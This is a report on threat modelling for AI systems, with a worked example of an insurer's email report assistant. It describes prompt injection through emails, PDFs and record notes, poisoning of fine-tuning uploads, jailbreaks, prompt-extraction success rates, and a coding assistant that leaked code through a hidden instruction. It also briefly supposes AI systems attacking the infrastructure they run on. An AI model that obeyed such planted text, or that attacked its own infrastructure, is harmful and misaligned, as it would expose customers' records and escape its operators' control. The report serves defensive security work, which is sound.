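# Threat modelling for AI systems across the development and deployment lifecycle

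## What a threat model of an AI system is

A threat model is a written account of a system's assets, its adversaries, and the possible attacks and failures, ranked by priority. Producing one is called threat modelling. Software engineers have written threat models since the 1990s, and organisations that build or use AI now write them for their AI models and the products around them. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its version of threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacker's side and the defender's.

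Other definitions are narrower. The Threat Modeling Manifesto describes threat modeling as analysis of a system "to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". This definition suits conventional software better than AI systems. A chatbot, for example, can do damage by giving a customer a wrong answer even when nobody is attacking it. A threat model of an AI system therefore has to cover failures as well as attacks.

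Threat modelling usually involves two organisations, the developer that trains the model and the deployer that uses it in a product or service. A bank that rents a language model over the internet for its help desk is a deployer. It can change the help desk but not the model, so its threat model will differ from the developer's.

### The basic terms

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and pays small refunds. The shop took a ready-made language model and trained it further on its old chat logs.

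An asset is anything whose loss, corruption or exposure would matter. The shop's assets include its order records, the refund money, the chat logs and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft by the security group of the web's main standards body, also counts people as assets and uses "harm" only for impacts that hurt them.

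A threat is a possible event that would do damage. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) includes any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that would have an undesirable effect. By that definition, the shop faces one threat if a stranger could get a customer's address, and another if the chatbot could promise a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

A vulnerability is a weakness that allows a threat to occur. If the chatbot looks up any order number without checking who is asking, the missing check is a vulnerability, and a person who types in other people's order numbers is carrying out an attack. The attack vector is the route the attack takes to reach the system, which here is the chat window. In other cases it could be an email attachment or a downloaded model.

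A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The shop has one between the chat window, where anybody can type anything, and the order database. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* advises teams to draw these boundaries on their diagrams because an attacker is likely to first gain access there.

An adversary profile describes a particular attacker's aims, knowledge, access, skill and budget. One profile for the shop might describe a customer who wants refunds he is not owed, knows nothing about the model, can use only the public chat window and has one evening to try. A gang that trades in stolen addresses, with more money and patience, would need a separate profile.

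A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, with or without an attacker. A chatbot that invents a returns policy is an everyday example. The security literature gives little help with such failures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, explicitly excludes flaws such as inaccuracy that cause trouble without an adversary, so a team that worked from it alone would not list the invented policy as a failure mode.

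Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a model's input makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type the text into the chat window (direct injection) or leave it in something the model will process later, such as a product review (indirect injection).

Data poisoning means planting training examples that change how the trained model behaves. A dishonest employee could write fake conversations in which the shop grants every refund to customers who use a certain phrase, then slip them into the shop's chat logs. The next version of the chatbot might learn to do the same.

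### The four questions

Most current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them in this form:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

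Many people know the first question as "What are we building?", and Packt's *How To Use This Book* has an older version that opens with "What are you building?" Shostack objects to that wording because it suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including parts it finished long ago that are now very hard to change. He would rather have each team look at what it is working on now, which is still easy to change. He admits that some of his colleagues are very worried about threats that appear only when the parts are combined, but he thinks that continually widening the scope leaves a team with fewer findings it can act on.

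The worry raised by Shostack's colleagues is more justified for AI products than he allows. A language model that follows instructions planted in its input does little damage by itself, and neither does a refund tool that works as designed. The danger comes from connecting them, which is often done by a different organisation from the one that trained the model. A team can follow Shostack's advice about scope and still draw the boundary widely enough to include whatever the model can reach.

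After the first question, W3C asks who is affected, including people who never use the product. The shop's old chat logs probably mention some of these non-users, such as a neighbour who took in a parcel.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain. Shostack has seen technical staff get stuck on what counts as a threat, and executives and engineers misunderstand each other because they lack shared terms. The plain wording lets the shop's refund clerk contribute, and she may well know more about fraud than the engineers do.

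The third question is about how to respond to the problem, and fixing it is only one option. W3C lists four responses: eliminate the threat or the asset, reduce the threat, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. The shop could remove the chatbot's refund tool, keep the tool but cap each payment, or buy insurance against fraud. It might also accept the occasional rude reply. The written account should include any decision to do nothing and the reason for it, so that the next team does not have to guess.

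The practitioners disagree slightly on the last question. The Manifesto asks whether the team did a "good enough" job, which suits organisations that are new to the practice. Shostack, one of the Manifesto's authors, thinks this version draws attention away from the longer run, when a team can check whether incident reports and outside testers are turning up fewer or less severe problems.

### Where the practice comes from

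In April 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published a short article in an internal Microsoft journal. They sorted threats to the company's products into six kinds, whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user can deny having done something and nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, security experts of the time usually thought hard about a system and then published their conclusions, but Kohnfelder and Garg were the first to structure the search for threats so that other people could carry it out. The method spread, although the article was not public for more than a decade.

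In December of the same year, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that "security" has no meaning until one also asks "Secure from whom?" and for how long. Attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. Organised criminals will pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while a bored graduate student will probably not resort to bribery.

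Research on attacks against machine learning developed separately but arrived at a similar practice. The first poisoning attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2006 and 2008, targeted security tools that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. Researchers in this field usually state what the attacker wants, knows and can access before they report whether an attack worked.

Vassilev and colleagues have turned that custom into a standard vocabulary. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong outputs chosen by the attacker, or to extract private information. For systems that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, which is to get around the owner's restrictions on use. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing and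 uses the system as any customer would. Access covers what the attacker can alter or query, such as the training data, the weights, the chat window or the documents the model will process.

White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less. For the shop, the customer with a free evening is a black-box attacker, and a former engineer who kept a copy of the weights and training data is close to a white-box one.

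### What differs from ordinary software

AI systems are software, so they have software's usual weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, unpatched servers and bad code in third-party libraries. A threat model that covered only AI-specific attacks would miss the easiest ways to break into the system. But trained models also have four properties with no close counterpart in ordinary software.

Programmers can usually fix ordinary software by finding and rewriting the lines responsible for a fault, but a trained model has no such lines. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, which in turn depend on more text than anyone could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Some public training sets consist only of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and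 replace its pages. Everyone who downloads the set afterwards then gets the attacker's text in their training data. Publishers can counter this attack by issuing a digital fingerprint of each page for downloaders to check. Poisoned text that was already on the page when the publisher took the fingerprint is much harder to find. Researchers have also shown that hidden behaviour in a ready-made model can survive further training by the organisation that adopts it.

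A language model also receives instructions and data through the same channel. This weakness is usually compared to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which define the command in advance so that the database never treats the user's text as part of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why developers can't simply copy this remedy for language models. A model receives its operator's rules, a customer's question and the text of a product review as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are instructions and which are data.

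Whether an attack succeeds also depends on chance. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same attack on the same system may fail once and succeed later, and researchers therefore report success rates. In work that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the operators' hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset, and in other tests models leaked email addresses at rates above 8%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures are no guide to the risk today, but they show the form that the evidence takes. A threat model needs to record how often an attack works with a given level of access and number of tries, rather than simply whether the system is vulnerable.

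The last property, which follows from the others, is that many of these weaknesses have no patch. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in common use. Mathematicians have begun to prove limits on what some popular defences can achieve. Developers adopt defences that seem to work and rely on them until somebody finds a way round them.

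The NCSC thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully stopped in the way that SQL injection can be. This is an expert forecast about systems that process text as current language models do, not a proof. Proposed remedies also have drawbacks. The Record reports that the NCSC post discusses one whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

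The practical advice is to assume that some attacks will get through. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) recommends that organisations focus on limiting the damage. The shop may never manage to make its chatbot ignore every planted instruction, but it can write an ordinary, patchable rule that stops the refund tool from issuing more than a small sum without a human's approval.

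How far the older methods fall short is not fully settled. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls methods such as STRIDE insufficient for generative AI, but the study tested three methods that other researchers had already adapted to AI. Even these gave limited support for threats from suppliers and from human error or misplaced trust. The test covered one small company's system, and the team behind that system supplied seven survey answers. The results give good reason to doubt that any ready-made method is complete, but they are weaker evidence of how plain STRIDE would have performed on the same system.

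### Two senses of "threat model"

People who work on AI safety also use "threat model" to mean the causal path from something a model can do to harm in the world. A developer worried about computer crime might write out this path: the model can find flaws in software; a criminal gets access to it; its help lets him into networks he could not have entered alone; the defenders notice too late; a hospital loses its records. The analyst then tries to judge how likely each step is and where someone could stop the sequence. The harm can happen without anyone attacking the model, which may work exactly as its developer built it to.

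Both senses of "threat model" cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In the first sense a jailbreak is an attack on the system, and in the second it is one step on the criminal's path to the hospital. Vassilev and colleagues can catalogue jailbreaks without saying what the attacker intends to do next, because much the same techniques work for many kinds of misuse. Estimating how much harm would follow requires separately tracing the path from the jailbreak to the harm.

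This report mainly covers attacks on AI systems and failures that happen without an attacker. It uses estimation methods from the second sense of the term where they are useful, mostly for events too rare or too new for anyone to have counted.

### The stages of a system's life

Every kind of threat depends on when it arises in the life of an AI system, which has seven stages: data collection, training, testing, release, operation, update and retirement. Researchers have concentrated on training and on use after release. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a fuller sequence, from data collection through training and evaluation to broad public access and monitoring, with loops back for improvements.

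An attack can enter at one stage and do its damage at another. The employee plants fake chats during data collection, but the shop loses money during operation, perhaps a year later and after the model has passed its tests. An update means repeating some of the stages, since new training data or a new tool may invalidate earlier test results. The list ends with retirement because switching off the chatbot does not delete the chat logs, the copies of the weights or the password it used to access the order database.

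## Mapping the system, its lifecycle and its adversaries

A team usually answers Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", with a diagram and a few pages of notes. The diagram shows where data comes from, which programs and people handle it, and where it ends up. The notes list the assets and describe the likely attackers.

### The example: a report assistant

A fictitious insurance company serves as an example. Its customers email a shared mailbox about their claims, often attaching PDFs such as repair bills. An assistant built on a language model reads each email and its attachments, looks up the customer's record and drafts a report on the claim. A claims handler corrects the draft and sends it to the customer. The system resembles one in a published case study, but all the company's figures are illustrative: 40,000 emails a month, 200,000 customer records and 20 claims handlers.

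The company rents a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's servers. Once a month the company uploads past correspondence to the developer for fine-tuning, which trains the model further so that its drafts read more like the handlers' own letters. The company's other suppliers are the volunteers who maintain the free software that extracts text from PDFs, and a firm that stores its logs.

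The system's most obvious assets are the customer records and the correspondence. The list should also include the fine-tuned model, the instructions that go into every prompt, the passwords for the mailbox and the record database, and the logs. It should include the drafts too, because a report that promises the wrong sum costs the company money whether or not anyone caused the error deliberately.

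### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of symbol. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, such as the customer and the model's developer. Processes, such as the PDF converter and the model, do something with data. Data stores hold data, and flows are the arrows connecting the other symbols. The team then draws dashed lines across the arrows wherever data or commands cross a trust boundary.

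The easiest way to find the arrows is to follow one email from its arrival to the last place that keeps a copy. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger et al., 2026), a method for finding privacy threats with the help of language models, turns the finished diagram into an inventory that lists each flow's source, destination, data type, sensitivity, purpose and lifecycle stage. At a small company, a spreadsheet is enough. The lifecycle column is useful because people who draw a running system tend to forget flows that happen once a month.

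For the report assistant, the inventory would begin like this:

| Flow | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to mailbox | Emails and PDFs | From the public internet into the company |
| Mailbox to PDF converter | Attachments | From a stranger's file into the company's software |
| Mailbox and converter to model | The customer's text, joined to the company's instructions | From untrusted text to a process that may follow it |
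| Model to lookup tool | The customer number to search for | From model output to the record database |
| Lookup tool to model | A customer record | Depends on who wrote the text in the record |
| Model to claims handler | Draft report | From model output to a person who can commit the company |
| Mail archive to fine-tuning service | Past correspondence | From customers' old text to the model's future behaviour |
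| All processes to log | Copies of prompts, records and drafts | None inward, but more people can open the log than the database |

### Boundaries created by a model that reads text

When a language model reads an email, a sentence in the message can work as a command. An engineer diagramming ordinary mail software would draw no trust boundary between the mailbox and the program that displays the message, because both belong to the company and a sentence in an email can't do anything to a database. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists several cases of text working as a command, including a hidden instruction in a merge request (a proposed code change) that made GitLab's coding assistant send private source code to the attacker. A diagram that showed only network connections would have had no boundary between the merge request and the assistant.

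The team should therefore mark a boundary on every arrow into a model that carries text an outsider could have written, and treat anything the model produces afterwards as no more trustworthy than that text. If the insurer's lookup tool will fetch the record for any customer number the model supplies, a stranger who sends the right email can in effect search the database.

The record database has the same problem, even though it looks like the safest source on the diagram. Handlers paste sentences from customers' emails into each record's notes field, so a planted instruction could stay there for months until the assistant next opens that record. To find such places, the team has to ask who originally wrote the text in each store, because the store's owner may not have written it.

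### Assets and access at each stage

The diagram shows the system in normal operation. Attacks can enter long before then, so the team also needs a table of what exists at each stage and who can access it. Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) names seven data components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, the interfaces through which other programs call them (APIs), and the software kits for building on them (SDKs). He warns policymakers against focusing on one component at a time, as they did with training data around 2017 and have done more recently with weights. Companies can make the same mistake when they list their assets. Sherman leaves AI agents out of his framework for simplicity, so a team that starts from his seven components has to add agents' tools and permissions itself.

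This is the table for the report assistant. The insurer is the deployer.

| Stage | Assets present | Who can write to them | Who can read them | Who can see evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Past emails, attachments, handlers' corrections | Customers, handlers, the engineer who maintains the export script | Handlers, IT staff | Deployer |
| Training | Original and fine-tuned weights, uploaded correspondence | Developer; deployer only through its upload | Developer | Developer; deployer sees only its own upload |
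| Testing | Test emails, expected reports, test copy of the records | Deployer's engineers | Engineers and contractors | Deployer, for its own tests; developer, for tests of the original model |
| Release | Instructions, passwords, PDF software, chosen model version | Deployer, developer, software suppliers | Deployer's engineers; developer for the model | Each party for its own part |
| Operation | Incoming mail, records, drafts, logs | Anyone with an email address; handlers | Handlers, IT staff, log supplier; developer for prompts and drafts | Deployer for lookups and drafts; developer for break-ins on its servers; log supplier for access to the logs |
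| Update | New monthly upload, new model version, new software versions | Customers, developer, software suppliers | Deployer's engineers; developer | Deployer sees changed drafts; developer sees changed weights; suppliers see tampering with their code |
| Retirement | Mail archive, old model versions, backups, passwords still in force | Anyone who still has a working password | IT staff, developer, log supplier | Developer for leftover weights; deployer only if it keeps monitoring |

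Customers count as writers at the data collection stage because their emails become training examples a month later, although nobody at the insurer gave them permission to alter training data. Locking the archive wouldn't prevent poisoning, because the emails arrive by the normal route. Sherman says more generally that access controls and encryption are poor remedies for poisoning, and that the data itself needs to be filtered.

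The last column also shows how little the deployer of a hosted model can inspect. The insurer can't examine the weights or the original model's training text. It also can't see which of the developer's employees looked at its uploads, or whether an intruder is on the developer's servers. It can send emails through the assistant and examine the results, and it can search its own prompts, lookups and uploads.

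Suppose that in March the drafts start to recommend unusually generous payments. The February upload may have contained planted emails, or the developer may have changed the model. The insurer can't tell which from the drafts alone. It could investigate better if it had kept a copy of every upload and run the same test emails after every change, but it would probably still need the developer's help. The threat model should list each thing the insurer can't inspect and what it relies on instead, such as a contract clause that obliges the developer to report break-ins.

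### Adversary profiles

An attacker profile should cover aims, knowledge, access, skill and budget. Access needs the most detail because being able to write to a system is separate from being able to read from it. For example, an outsider can put text into the insurer's assistant at will but can't see the draft, only the report that a handler eventually sends.

The insurer settles on three profiles, with illustrative budgets. The first is a dishonest claimant who wants a larger payment than he is owed. He knows only what any customer knows, can send as many emails and PDFs as he likes, and has $200 and a month of evenings. He has no technical training but can copy tricks from the internet.

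A data-theft gang wants to steal customer records in bulk and sell them. It can guess the general design of the assistant, employs professional hackers, and will spend $100,000 over several months if the records are worth more than that. It starts with no access but may be able to buy an employee's stolen password.

The third profile is a departing engineer who feels badly treated. She maintains the export script, knows the assistant's instructions by heart, can read the logs and can change the monthly upload. She has no budget and doesn't need one. Companies are often reluctant to write down such a profile, but *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, identifies insiders and known software vulnerabilities as critical concerns in practical deployments.

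Some security specialists would add the AI system itself to the list of possible attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of work. Threat modelling of systems that attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Four of the paper's twelve authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. Treating the system as an attacker has little purpose for an assistant that can only look up a record and write a draft, but it makes more sense for a developer whose agents can run commands on its servers.

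### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Teams that invent their own attacker profiles tend to disagree about what "a capable attacker" means. The US research organisation RAND (2024) tried to give AI developers a common scale in a report on protecting model weights from theft. The report defines five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it sets a security level (SL) that should stop most operations of that class.

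| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
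| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and a log of who opened what. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection, unless they are in production use, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5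 requires eight.

RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible each of 38 attack routes was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores show that what belongs on the map depends on the adversary. Tricking staff into giving up passwords or access scores 3 even for amateurs, so it is always in scope. Bribery goes from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, so a developer worried about criminal gangs has to consider its employees' debts and grievances. Getting a spy hired scores 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so the map has to include the recruitment process when the adversary is OC4 or OC5.

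These numbers are rounded expert judgements about an average technology company with only basic protection. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and they agreed much less about states than about amateurs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies the classes unchanged to protecting research know-how.

For the insurer, the attacker classes are more useful than the security levels. It doesn't hold the weights, so it can use SL1 to SL5 mainly to ask the developer which class of attacker they can keep out. RAND's report covers theft of weights but leaves out data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't run code, so a developer could reach SL4 and still host an assistant that gives one customer's address to another.

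The scale also combines money and access in one number, which describes outsiders better than insiders. The data-theft gang and the departing engineer both fall into OC3. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, but it admits that the defensive measures only partly overlap. For example, vetting the PDF software would not stop the engineer. A deployer should record access separately in each profile and use the class only as shorthand for skill and budget.

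If the dishonest claimant were the only adversary, the insurer's map could stop at the mailbox, the prompt, the lookup tool and the draft. The gang adds staff passwords, unpatched software, suppliers and backups, and the engineer adds the logs, the export script and the test environment. An OC4 attacker would extend the map to the developer's staff and data centres, which the insurer cannot defend. Most insurers could reasonably leave state attackers out and record why, though one that covers the homes of government ministers should probably reconsider.

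A company can choose different classes for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its research know-how at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Similarly, the insurer could plan for the gang when protecting customer records and only for the claimant when protecting its report templates.

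### How much access attackers have in practice

A profile can also overestimate what an attacker can do, as academic research often has. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI what outsiders could access in their systems. They then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied kinds of attack.

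All six attacks were possible against at least some systems, but attackers often had less access than researchers had assumed. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered even more. Only 6.6% of respondents said that their training data was open to outsiders, and at most 11% drew between 10% and 30% of it from public sources that an attacker might tamper with. Attacks that fool a model were feasible against 4.1% of the systems when they required the model's weights and 34.6% when they required only queries.

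Respondents' limits on queries tended towards extremes. About 37% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Most published methods for copying a model through its answers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

The survey ran from April to July 2023 and is best read as a record of that period. Its answers are self-reported, come mostly from Europe and North America, and cover only the routes respondents knew about. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey is weak evidence about companies that rent a hosted model, as the insurer does.

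Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, and the newer evidence is indirect. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes agents that run commands on computers, change cloud servers and pay out cryptocurrency. Its pipeline rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents. Agents repeated the original mistake between 18% and 33% of the time in the rebuilt versions, compared with at most 1% in the control versions. Because the sample includes only reported incidents, these figures don't show what share of companies is exposed. But they do suggest a gap in the 2023 questions, which concerned who could access the model, its data and its outputs. A profile written now also has to cover the systems the model can act on.

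The survey's method is still useful for checking a profile. If each of the insurer's 40,000 monthly emails becomes one training example, an attacker who needs to control 10% of them must write 4,000 emails unnoticed, which the dishonest claimant could not do. Grosse and colleagues mention a few image-related attacks that need less than 3%, but even 3% would take 1,200 emails. The 200 he might plausibly send amount to 0.5%, and testing is needed to find out whether that is enough to change the drafts. The departing engineer can replace any share of the examples by editing the export script.

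### Maps that are too narrow or too wide

Teams most often forget the parts of a system that customers never see, such as its tools. *aiAuthZ* (2026) repeats press and vendor reports that a software package called postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before its maker added code that stole emails. If the insurer draws its mail connection as a plain arrow, without naming the software package or its supplier, nobody has the job of checking new releases.

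Logs are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of the defence. The insurer's log contains every prompt, and therefore a copy of every customer record the assistant has looked up. The database administrator may have restricted the database to 20 handlers while the whole IT department and an outside firm could read much of the same data in the log. The assistant itself can create a similar leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access can show employees material they have no right to open. The insurer's lookup tool could likewise show a handler claims filed by co-workers, even if the handler isn't allowed to see them.

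Suppose that last spring an engineer copied 5,000 real records into the test environment to get realistic results, and reused the live database password to save time. The team left the environment off the map because no customer uses it. It would be an attractive target for the gang, since it holds real records and a working password behind weaker protection.

A map can also include too much. If the insurer's three-person security team includes the developer's data centres, every handler's home network and the power supply, the map will have hundreds of entries, most with nobody responsible for them. RAND's list of routes includes a military takeover, which scores 1 for the first four classes and only 2 for the last, so an insurer gains nothing by copying it into its own threat model.

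A workable rule is to include a component if an adversary in one of the written profiles could reach it, or if its failure could change a report or expose a record. Each component needs a named person who can act on problems with it. If that person works for another organisation, as with the weights, the insurer should record the component as an assumption, with the supplier's name and the date someone last asked about it.

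## Methods for listing threats

Once the insurer's team has a diagram and three adversary profiles, it can turn to Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?" An open discussion will mostly turn up attacks that somebody in the room has heard of recently. Listing methods give the team a fixed set of prompts, so that it also examines the dull parts of the diagram.

### STRIDE, element by element

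Kohnfelder and Garg applied their six categories to a product as a whole. Analysts now often apply them to one symbol of the data-flow diagram at a time, which is slower but less likely to miss something. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) explains which categories go with which symbol. The analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for an external entity; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a flow or a data store; and all six categories for a process. For each pairing, the analyst either identifies a concrete threat or decides to move on. The eight rows of the insurer's flow inventory alone give 24 pairings.

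Some pairings hardly change when the system contains a model. Somebody could email the insurer under a policyholder's name, and a real policyholder could later deny having sent an email, but any system that accepts email has both problems. Other pairings change a good deal. Tampering with the flow that carries past correspondence to the fine-tuning service includes a customer poisoning the training data through their own emails. Tampering with the record database includes an instruction that a handler has unknowingly pasted into a notes field, even if every claim amount and address in that record is still correct.

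The model is a process, so it gets all six categories:

| Category | Meaning for a learned model | Example in the report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates the model's service, or the model mistakes one person's text for another's | A sentence in a PDF claims to come from the head of claims |
| Tampering | Someone alters the model's behaviour through its training data, weights or input | Planted emails in the monthly upload make later drafts more generous |
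| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to the data, model version or person behind it | The company can't show whether the model or a handler wrote a promise to pay |
| Information disclosure | The model reveals training text, its instructions or other material from its prompt | A draft contains an address from another customer's old correspondence |
| Denial of service | Inputs use up the computing time or budget | Someone sends hundreds of 900-page PDFs |
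| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gets the model to do what he may not do himself | An email makes the lookup tool fetch a stranger's record |

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) proposes a similar but narrower mapping. For example, it equates elevation of privilege with bypassing a model's safety training. That suits a public chatbot, but a model that fetches a stranger's record because an email asked for it may not have broken any rule it learned in training, so the insurer would miss its most serious threat if it looked only for jailbreaks.

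One attack can also fit several categories. The false message from the head of claims is spoofing, but it also tampers with the model's input and may lead to disclosure. The team should record it once, under whichever heading brought it to mind. A more serious problem is that STRIDE doesn't cover failures without an attacker. A draft that misreads an honest repair bill fits none of the six categories, so the team needs a separate way to find such errors.

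### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a flat list of threats, but many attacks combine several steps. Schneier's attack trees show these combinations by marking each node below the attacker's goal as either OR, where any one branch is enough, or AND, where the attacker needs every branch.

Here is a small tree for the report assistant. Each step has a cost to the attacker and a probability of success, given that the earlier steps on its route have succeeded. The figures are illustrative.

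- Goal: obtain another customer's record (OR)
  - Route A, by email (AND)
    - Planted text makes the assistant look up that customer: 0.2, $100
    - The draft includes details from the record: 0.5, no cost
    - A handler sends the draft without noticing: 0.1, no cost
  - Route B, with a stolen password (AND)
    - The attacker buys a handler's password: 0.3, $2,000
    - The attacker gets past the second login check: 0.1, $3,000
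  - Route C, by bribing someone at the firm that stores the logs: 0.02, $20,000

An AND node costs the sum of its branches, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. Route A therefore costs $100, route B $5,000 and route C $20,000, so the cheapest way to reach the goal costs $100.

Probabilities multiply at an AND node. Route A succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01 and route B with 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. At the OR node, the probability is 0.03 if the attacker tries only the most promising route. If he tries all three and they succeed or fail independently, it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 0.059. Independence is doubtful here, since a bribed employee might find a password in the logs.

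The adversary profiles then rule out the routes each attacker can't afford. The dishonest claimant has $200, so he can afford only route A, while the data-theft gang can afford all three. The tree also shows where a defence would do most good. If the lookup tool could open only the sender's own record, the first step of route A would become very hard, and the route would rarely succeed. Training that cut the share of bad drafts handlers miss from 0.1 to 0.05 would only halve the route's probability.

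Giving each step a single probability of success can mislead when the attacker can easily try again. If each planted email had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A handler who caught one such email would watch for more, which would lower that figure, but reporting 1% would still understate the risk.

There is little evidence that attack trees help people find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 students that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are written scenarios of how someone might abuse a system. The students may have found more threats with the trees, but the experimenters didn't check whether the threats were correct. A tree is probably most useful after the first list of threats exists, for the two or three outcomes the company fears most.

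### Methods made for AI systems

Several researchers have adapted these tools to AI, mostly by adding things for the analyst to examine. Mauri and Damiani published one of the earliest adaptations, STRIDE-AI, in 2021. As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise it, the analyst starts from the assets that exist during data collection, training and deployment, and asks how each could fail and which security property, such as integrity or confidentiality, the failure would violate. The insurer's mail archive, for instance, needs integrity because it becomes training data.

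The 2026 framework by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz has the same name but is separate work. It divides a system into five layers (user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources) and adds a sequence of steps from scoping to a final report. The modelling team marks trust boundaries where data meets the model, applies the six adapted categories at each boundary, and builds attack trees for the results. In the one case study, the researchers used the framework to identify instructions planted in customers' emails as a likely threat to a test chatbot. They then tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and their fixes reduced the share that succeeded from 80% to 15%. It is unknown whether the framework finds threats that other methods miss, because nobody applied another method to the same chatbot.

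ADMIn (2024) gives separate lists of attack types for the dataset, the model and the input. ThreatFinderAI (2024) is a software tool that adds symbols for AI-specific elements, such as prompts and ready-made models, to the data-flow diagram. It then builds graphs of possible attacks from public catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS, a collection of known attacks on AI systems.

MAESTRO is meant for systems built from AI agents. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a way to separate infrastructure, models, agents and plugins into layers before looking for threats in each one. This could help a company whose agents call other agents, since a diagram of such a system soon becomes unreadable without layers. The article gives no test results to show that the method works.

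LINDDUN is a method for privacy, named after seven kinds of threat: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation, which means that a user can't deny having done something, is the reverse of repudiation, which STRIDE lists as a threat. For example, a log that proves a customer once mentioned an illness helps the insurer in a dispute but may harm the customer.

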